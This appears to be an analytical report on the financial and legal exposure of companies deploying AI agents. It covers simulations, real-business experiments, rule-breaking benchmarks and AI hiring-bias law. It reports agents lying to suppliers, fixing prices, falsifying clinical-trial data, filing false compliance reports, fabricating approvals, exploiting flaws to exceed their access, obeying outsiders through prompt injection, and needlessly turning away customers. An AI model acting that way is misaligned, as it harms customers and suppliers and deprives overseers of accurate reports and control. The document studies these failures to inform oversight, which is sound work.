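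Some of the lies worked. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an earlier distributor's charges.

The agents were openly opportunistic in coordinating prices. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 noted in one game that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

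Models did not need these tactics to make a profit. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score without lying. Over six games in the Arena, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, about $108 more per game, and still won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance in the Arena, but the $11,182 it cites is the model's score from working alone.

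Conduct has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found deception in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a regression in Fable 5. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

Claudius lost its owner money by giving customers too much, whereas several of the 2026 models protected their balance at the expense of customers and suppliers. The instructions may partly explain this, since Vending-Bench rewards only the final balance and imposes little or no penalty for ignoring a refund request. A real customer could dispute the payment or sue, and a real supplier could stop delivering. A company that judges its agent by profit alone could overlook these risks until they lead to losses.

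### Businesses with real money

Agents have done much worse outside the simulation. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It gained five users, earned no new revenue and lost $447.

The company then repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours the models had earned nothing and lost nearly $3,200 in total. About $2,800 of that went on fees for using the models, and $360 on purchases and other transactions. Counting only the agents' errors would therefore have left out most of the loss.

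That total excludes the largest potential harm. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. A business that failed to notice them could have owed refunds to anyone who paid and been accused of fraud.

In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business began on November 30, 2026 with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The agents could advertise but could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to make refunds easy.

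All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. It sold nothing and even turned away customers whose orders it could have filled. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly energy reports for builders and funeral programmes, but it lost an average of $203 per business because of its advertising costs. Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256 per business.

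Three days is too short to judge a new business, which may need weeks to earn back its advertising. Andon Labs also did not have people run comparable businesses under the same rules. The test does show that a low loss can be a misleading measure of an agent's skill. An agent that refuses every refund or places no orders will avoid most costly errors but fail at the job.

### Incident costs that companies report

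The experiments involved hundreds or thousands of dollars, while surveys of large companies report far higher figures on much weaker evidence. For WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), the Harris Poll questioned 300 US executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in May and June 2026. In the survey, 86% said their organisation had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident in the past year, and 21% put the cost of their worst incident at $1 million or more, including 2% who put it at $15 million or more.

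The survey also asked about the total cost of all incidents over the year, and 43% of respondents put it at $2 million or more. WitnessAI describes this in one place as a share of everyone surveyed and in another as a share of those who reported incidents, which would be about 37% of the whole sample. Either way, at least one respondent in seven reported a total of $2 million or more without any single incident reaching $1 million. Each of those organisations would need to have had at least three expensive incidents in a year. That is possible, but some respondents may have been guessing.

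The figures are executives' own estimates, and WitnessAI, which paid for the survey, sells products for controlling AI systems. The figures also cover much more than agents' mistakes, because the survey asked about AI incidents in general and counted legal fees, fines and the lost value of intellectual property. Among senior executives, 28% put the worst incident at $1 million or more, compared with 18% of vice presidents. Senior executives may know about costs that vice presidents do not, or the two groups may work at different kinds of company. Like the public lists of incidents, the survey answers do not include the number of actions agents took, so a retailer could not use them to estimate its own expected loss.

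## Misalignment, mistakes and misconfiguration

Suppose the retailer's agent refunds a customer $900, although its instructions set a limit of $200. The retailer needs to know the reason to decide what to fix, but the payment record looks the same in every case. The agent may have worked out a refund of $90 and entered 900. It may have had every figure right and paid anyway, because that was the quickest way to close the case. Or the customer's email may have contained a fake instruction from a manager. In each case, the refund went through because the payment system accepts refunds of any size.

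An agent makes a mistake when it fails at its intended task. It is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or deployer did not intend, and manipulated when an outsider steers it. Each of these can explain why an agent chose an action. Many incidents also have a second cause, excess permission (access the job does not require), which allows the action to take effect. Excess permission often comes from a misconfiguration, such as a wrong setting.

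### A test for each cause

Each test changes one thing and asks whether the harm would still have happened.

| Cause | Test | The $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Would the right information, correctly read, have prevented the act? | The agent pays $90 once it enters the figure correctly |
| Misalignment | Does the agent still do it with the correct facts and the rule in front of it? | The agent notes the $200 limit and pays $900 anyway |
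| Manipulation | Does the act disappear without the outsider's input? | The agent stops overpaying once the fake instruction is gone |
| Excess permission | Could narrower access have blocked the act and still let the agent do its job? | A $200 cap in the payment system would have stopped it |

A company can run these tests on a copy of its systems. One rerun proves little because a model's output varies. But if the agent overpays in 12 of 20 reruns with the original email and in none of 20 with the fake instruction removed, the retailer has good evidence of manipulation.

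Unclear instructions can look like misalignment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. As the instructions against cheating became more explicit, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the less explicit instructions, some models may have treated looking up the answer as allowed. But the strictest version also warned that cheating meant automatic failure, so the threat may have reduced cheating more than the clearer wording did. Eight models still cheated under that version, which unclear instructions cannot easily explain.

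An agent can be misaligned in this sense without having an agenda of its own. An agent that breaks a payment rule to finish its assigned job is misaligned, because the deployer wanted the job done within the rules. Anthropic uses the narrower term "agentic misalignment" for a model that follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

### The tests applied to earlier incidents

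Excess permission is the easiest cause to establish because people can inspect the access settings. PocketOS's token for managing web domains could also delete a database, and Replit's agent could change live data during a code freeze. Narrower access would have prevented both deletions. Amazon blamed access settings for its outage.

It is harder to tell why those agents chose to delete anything, and the evidence does not show whether either deletion was a mistake or misalignment. Replit's agent had the freeze in its instructions, which suggests misalignment, but it may also have misinterpreted the empty query results. PocketOS's agent stated afterwards that it had wrongly guessed the deletion would affect only test data. Even if that is true, the mistake does not explain why it used a credential meant for another job.

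Other cases are clearer. The drinks maker's system made a mistake when it failed to recognise holiday labels. Customers talked Anthropic's shop agent into discounts, which is a mild form of manipulation, but the agent also lost money because it failed to check costs.

The lies in Vending-Bench are harder to classify. Some of the agents' conduct could be explained by a badly chosen goal, the final bank balance. Ignorance of the rules is a weaker explanation, at least for Claude Opus 5, which had noted that price-fixing was illegal before it moved towards fixing prices.

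### Rule-breaking under pressure to finish

Researchers can separate mistakes from misalignment better in controlled tests than in public incidents, because they know what information the agent had. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven organisations, including a retailer, a payments company and a health system. Each has a staff directory, internal documents, chat and work tools. In 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent a routine job and leaves. The agent cannot finish without breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim that is on hold for a fraud review. To follow the rules, it has to leave the job unfinished and report back.

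The researchers ran each scenario with the rule either in the user's request or in a company document. They also varied the pressure to finish. In the high-pressure version, they instructed the agent not to stop until the job was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows the average share of runs in which 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, broke the rule.

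| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Few of these violations happened because the agent missed the rule. Under pressure, the agent had opened the relevant passage before 98.3% of its violations of document rules. Lee and colleagues had another model examine a sample of these runs, and in 87 of 98 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agent most often gave the user's goal as its reason. Such a record is much better evidence of misalignment than an explanation an agent produces afterwards.

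The agents' own reports were a poor way to detect violations. In 60 of the 178 violations that the judging model reviewed, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied. One agent recorded an approval that the finance chief had never given and presented it as fact.

When the rule was in a document and there was pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The benchmark included none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

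A company can also put pressure on an agent by setting a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where the honest result falls short of a target. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model altered the laboratory results of the other 25 and described the changes as corrections to data.

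Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made clear that reaching it would be rewarded. In a 2026 update of the study, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs.

Direct orders made violations somewhat more common than incentives did. Of 473 pairs of runs, 109 had a violation in both versions, 50 only under the order and 30 only under the incentive. A company therefore cannot avoid the problem just by wording its targets softly.

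Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own runs. The models rated their conduct as unethical in 247 of the 298 runs with violations. They could therefore usually recognise a violation when asked, but this does not prove that the same judgement played any part during the runs.

Newer models did not reliably behave better. The violation rate rose in four of nine product families and fell in the other five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain.

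The December 2026 results of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, cover more recent models. The tracker measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the job. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 8.0%.

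*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. (The match with Grok 4.20's rate in the earlier benchmark is a coincidence.) The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

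Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad enough to cover both misalignment and carelessness. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have known about the other team and put its task ahead of their work, or it may never have checked, which is closer to a mistake. A company comparing models would want to avoid both, but the cheating rate alone does not show how much of the conduct was misaligned.

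### How far the tests resemble company work

The simulated organisations in Unfinished-Bench are much like real ones, with 1,301 staff and 471 internal documents between them. However, every approver is away and the agent cannot ask anyone for help. A company can remove some of the conflict by making it easy to ask. Li and colleagues warn that their benchmark is a stress test and does not estimate failure rates in actual use.

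Small changes in a scenario can also greatly affect how often models break the rules. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Models preparing a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for models preparing a grant renewal. A model that behaves well when a company tests it in one department could behave quite differently in another.

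Above all, these tests create conflicts between the job and the rules on purpose, so they do not measure how often such conflicts arise at work. If 1% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds involve a conflict, an agent that breaks the rule in 43.6% of conflicts would commit about 44 violations a month, while one that breaks it in 8.5% would commit eight or nine. If only one refund in 10,000 involves a conflict, even the worse agent would commit about one violation every two or three months. The retailer can estimate the share of refunds that involve a conflict from its own cases.

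There is less evidence from real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In some sessions, agents added code to a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These rates cover all the sessions, including those where the agent had no reason to break a rule, so they are more useful to a deployer than a stress-test score. However, they cover only coding, so they give little indication of how agents would handle refunds or purchasing.

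Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar conduct on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed restricted data and worked around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld details to protect the organisations involved, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell misalignment from mistakes in individual cases.

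These cases caused little harm, but they matter to businesses because a company may assume an agent can use only the tools it was given, when the agent can gain more access by exploiting a flaw or using a forgotten credential.

### Agents that outsiders can steer

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what happens when strangers can talk to agents that have wide access. They set up six agents with email, chat, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to make them fail.

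The team documented eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program without making sure the secret was gone.

The causes combined in that case. Someone presented the agent with a conflict over confidentiality, the agent responded with a step that failed to protect the information, and its access let it disable a program it needed. Shapira and colleagues also describe failed attempts, including one where an agent refused to help forge emails.

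The study shows that such failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. Like the agents in the study, a retailer's agent takes messages from strangers, so the social side of the experiment is realistic. The agents' level of access is less realistic, since a customer-service agent has no need to run arbitrary commands. The software was also unreliable, and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

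A larger test focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 testers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model was vulnerable to at least some of them.

The models that best resist manipulation by outsiders are not always the ones that best follow the rules. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company that chooses a model for its low cheating rate should therefore test separately how easily a customer can manipulate it.

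### One set of incidents, two explanations

People can disagree about whether the model or its access was the main problem in an incident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious.

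The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies the misconfiguration as the cause, rather than a model deciding to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites both a failure of operational security and models that reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

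Anthropic then approximated the test for a mistake by editing a record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and giving the edited record to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. False information about the simulation therefore cannot fully explain its conduct.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

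Both sets of incidents differ from typical business use because the testers had switched off safeguards and asked the models to carry out attacks. Anthropic considers the conduct in the four earlier incidents unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

### The argument that exposure is mainly an alignment problem

1. Companies deploy agents for work that requires judgement, so an agent has to be able to act wrongly if it is to act at all.
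2. When the job conflicts with a rule, agents often break the rule even though they have it in front of them.
3. This conduct causes more loss than mistakes, manipulation and unnecessary access do.
4. Therefore a company's exposure depends mainly on what its agents pursue.

The first premise is true of much business work. For example, an agent that can pay deserved refunds can usually pay undeserved ones too. The premise does not fit the PocketOS case, where the agent's job did not require the power to delete a live database.

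The second premise describes gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.7 well, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in fewer than one run in 100. Models might cheat more in real jobs, where the conflict may be sharper or last longer than in a test, but it is equally possible that real jobs offer easier ways out, such as asking a manager.

Evidence for the third premise is missing. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the collection Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents reported by users. About 79% had negligible or minor consequences and 3.4% were severe. The reports are unverified, and people choose whether to submit them, so they cannot be used to determine which cause is the most expensive. An agent's false report may hide a loss, which is a fair point in the argument's favor, but a hidden loss could also come from a mistake that nobody noticed.

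### The argument that exposure is mainly a permissions problem

1. An agent can cause a loss only through actions that its access makes possible.
2. A limit on access works whatever the agent's reason for acting.
3. In the serious cases, the company or its supplier could have set a limit that prevented the harm without hindering the job.
4. Therefore a company's exposure depends mainly on the access it gives its agents.

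The first premise has an exception, because an agent can also cause a loss by doing nothing, for instance by refusing a refund that the retailer owes or failing to reorder stock. Even when an agent causes a loss by acting, its access is not necessarily the main problem. A cashier cannot steal without access to the till, but a shop that suffers thefts would not conclude that tills are its main problem.

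The second premise is the best reason to favour this argument. A $200 cap in the payment system stops the $900 refund whether the agent mistyped the amount, ignored the rule or obeyed a fake manager, and the retailer does not have to find out which. Oversight can have the same advantage. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped and deceived. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

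The third premise fits Replit, PocketOS and probably Amazon. But a deleted database is more likely to become public than thousands of unfair decisions that an agent was permitted to make, so public incidents probably make the permissions argument look stronger than it is.

### Harm done wholly within permission

The two arguments differ most over harm that narrower permissions could not have prevented without also stopping the agent from doing its job. Suppose the retailer enforces its $200 limit in the payment system. The agent can still pay $150 to a customer who has returned nothing, or refuse a $150 refund to one who has returned the goods, because it must be able to approve and refuse payments to handle refunds.

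Some apparent cases of misalignment, mistakes or misconfiguration are actually permission problems. In Unfinished-Bench, many tools accepted an emergency option even though the situation did not meet the conditions for using it. A payment system can reject a payment that has only one signature, but if the company keeps an emergency option, someone or something has to judge whether there is an emergency. How much of the harm agents cause is within their permissions therefore depends partly on how much of a rule the software can check.

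The clinical-trial agent shows the same thing. It had permission to edit patients' records, but inviting patients does not require changing their laboratory results. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from falsifying the results, but not from giving a false account of them in its report, because writing the report was part of its job.

The Vending-Bench agents that lied to suppliers are a clearer case. An agent that negotiates by email must be able to write messages, and access limits cannot block only the false ones. The same is true of the agent that invoiced strangers for work it had not done. A company could require a person to approve every invoice, but then the agent would no longer be working on its own.

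These cases are evidence against the claim that exposure is mainly a permissions problem. They support the alignment argument only where the agent had the facts and the rule but acted against them. If the retailer's agent pays $150 because it misjudges a photograph of a damaged kettle, it still had the aim the retailer intended. Better alignment would not prevent that mistake, though a more capable model or a clearer photograph might.

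Permission limits are most useful against the largest losses. If a retailer that usually pays $400,000 a month in refunds caps the total at $500,000, a fault that pays every refund twice can add at most $100,000 a month to that amount. But if 5% of the usual $400,000 went to the wrong customers, the retailer would lose $20,000 a month without reaching the cap.

The retailer can investigate that $20,000 loss by checking a sample of refunds against the agent's logs. If the agent recorded a wrong price or overlooked a delivery date, the loss came from a mistake. If it wrote down the correct rule and then broke it, the likely cause is misalignment, unless the customer's message steered it. Some cases will remain unclear because an agent does not always write down its reasons.

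## Bias and discrimination in agents' decisions

Some wrong decisions form a pattern that can't be seen in any single case. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 1% of refunds at random, every customer runs the same small risk. But if the wrong refusals fall mostly on customers who write in halting English, the agent is biased, because its decisions systematically disadvantage a group in a way the task does not justify. Random errors even out between groups as the agent makes more decisions, but the disadvantage caused by bias persists.

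An agent can also be biased between products or suppliers. If a retailer's agent favours the first supplier on a list, the retailer usually just pays too much, but an employer or lender may be breaking the law if its agent disadvantages people because of their race, sex or age.

An agent can be biased without being misaligned, that is, without pursuing something its developer or deployer did not intend. Suppose the retailer tells a screening agent to prefer applicants who resemble its best warehouse staff, most of whom are young men. An agent that reads every application correctly and follows the instruction faithfully will favour young men. Similarly, a purchasing agent may try to find the best heater and still give too much weight to the one at the top of the page. Only some cases involve both bias and misalignment, such as when the retailer tells the screening agent to ignore age and the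 agent knowingly marks older applicants down anyway.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a requirement that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude many more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

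Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an applicant can win a disparate-impact case without proving that the employer meant to exclude anyone. The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

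An instruction to reject women would be disparate treatment. An instruction to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment could have a disparate impact, since women are more likely to have taken time off to raise children.

A common first check is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the retailer's agent screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and advances 300 men (30%) and 210 women (21%), the ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. The agent would need to advance 240 women to reach four-fifths.

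The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70 may be able to justify its criteria, and one with a ratio of 0.90 may still lose in court. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants, which affects whether chance could explain the gap.

| Applicants in each group | Share advancing | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
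|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | Yes, a gap this large would arise about one time in seven |
| 1,000 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | Hardly |
| 10,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | Hardly |

Combining results from different jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose the agent advances 40% of men and 20% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each type of job, both groups advance at 30% overall and the ratio of their rates is 1.0, even though women are half as likely as men to advance for warehouse jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found the same weakness in audits of AI hiring tools.

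The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic group. The Guidelines exclude age and disability, although other federal laws prohibit discrimination on both grounds.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. A 2025 executive order required agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, then stopped its disparate-impact investigations, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional.

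The Justice Department objects that the Guidelines expose employers to liability for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and so pressure them to discriminate by race. The retailer could face similar pressure over sex. It could raise its ratio from 0.70 to four-fifths by advancing 30 more women because they are women, but that would itself be disparate treatment. It could instead find the criterion that lowers women's scores and, if that criterion does not predict good work, drop it.

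Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows adds that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

Agents strengthen the case for a discrimination rule that does not depend on intent. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Operational Agency* (2026) that an AI system's autonomy obscures the human intent and foresight on which many legal doctrines rely. If a model has learned from past hiring records to mark down applicants with employment gaps, there may be no one who decided to exclude women or people who have been ill. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would then give those applicants little basis to sue.

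The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A lawyer quoted by the human resources association SHRM said in June that private plaintiffs could still sue and that the Guidelines remained in the federal code.

The EEOC may soon withdraw the Guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 20, 2026, the EEOC had submitted its withdrawal plan for White House review. The government's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the four-fifths rule, but employers and courts could still compare selection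 rates because the statute still requires proof of a disparity.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on AI hiring tools concerns Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and had been rejected every time. One was a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application, to Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

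In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. "Agent" here is a legal term that refers to the company, not its software. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to Workday.

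Lin did not think it mattered that software carried out the task. She reasoned that courts look at the function an employer delegates, and that treating software differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She also tested Workday's position against a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Unless the law covers employers' agents, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers did not know and the vendor was not the employer.

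The ruling dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections and on the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data.

Later rulings have widened the case without deciding whether anyone suffered discrimination:

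| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over could receive notice of the age claim and join it as a group |
| July 2025 | The group would include people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired |
| March 2026 | Job applicants, as well as employees, could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law could proceed, as could a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as employment gaps |

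The 2025 decision letting applicants join the Workday suit required them to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Some courts may not follow the March 2026 ruling, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026).

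By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers' own recruiters make the decisions, that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data does not include it. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

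Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason to doubt that the AI caused any particular rejection, but it is weak evidence about bias, because most applicants for a popular job get rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. Measuring the feature's effect would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers that had switched it on and at those that had not.

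The argument over who makes the decision is about how autonomous Workday's software is. The software only recommends when a recruiter reads its score and then chooses, but it acts as an agent in the AI sense when it rejects an applicant without a recruiter's involvement. The often-repeated figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications, which Sellers cites from court filings, does not show how many the software rejected on its own, because recruiters also use it to reject applicants themselves.

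### State and European rules

Employers are still exposed under state law despite the federal retreat. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

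New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a result of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

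The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers will have to assign competent people to that oversight, keep the systems' logs for at least six months and tell applicants that such a system is in use. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

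EU law already prohibits indirect discrimination by employers, a concept similar to disparate impact. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the prohibition covers age and disability. The AI Act's duties are meant to make such bias easier to prevent and prove.

### Experiments on hiring and lending

Researchers can test a model for bias by giving it the same application twice and changing only the applicant's apparent group, usually through the name. Any consistent difference in the model's decisions must then come from that change. The differences found vary in size and in which group they favor.

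In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, can favour Black over white applicants and women over men when deciding whether to interview them. The models showed little or no bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid it. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview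 rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. A gap between 42% and 30%, for example, would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.71. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so this bias also creates legal exposure.

The two teams' results probably differ in part because they tested different kinds of model. Developers train chat models extensively to avoid prejudice against minorities and women, which may make them overcorrect, while models that only match text get less of this training. Neither experiment varied the applicant's age, so neither is relevant to the main group claim against Workday.

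*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real mortgage applications with randomly assigned race and credit scores. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

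A lender should not assume that the same anti-bias instruction will work in its own system. Karvonen and Marks found that a similar instruction worked in simple tests but failed in realistic ones. They got better results by removing information about race and gender from the model's internal processing, which kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points. A company that rents a closed model from a developer can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internals.

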